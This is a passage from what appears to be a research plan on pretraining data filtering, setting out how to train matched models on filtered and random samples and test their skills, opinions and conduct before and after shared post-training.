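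4. *Train matched models.* Train one model on the filtered text and another on a random sample with the same number of distinct tokens, so that repetition can't explain the difference as it might have in the experiments with stars. If possible, add a third model trained on a quota sample and a fourth that sees source labels. Repeat at least some runs to measure chance variation. Test opinions and conduct as well as skills, and test again after giving every model the same post-training, because a filter's effect on values can shrink or even reverse at that stage.
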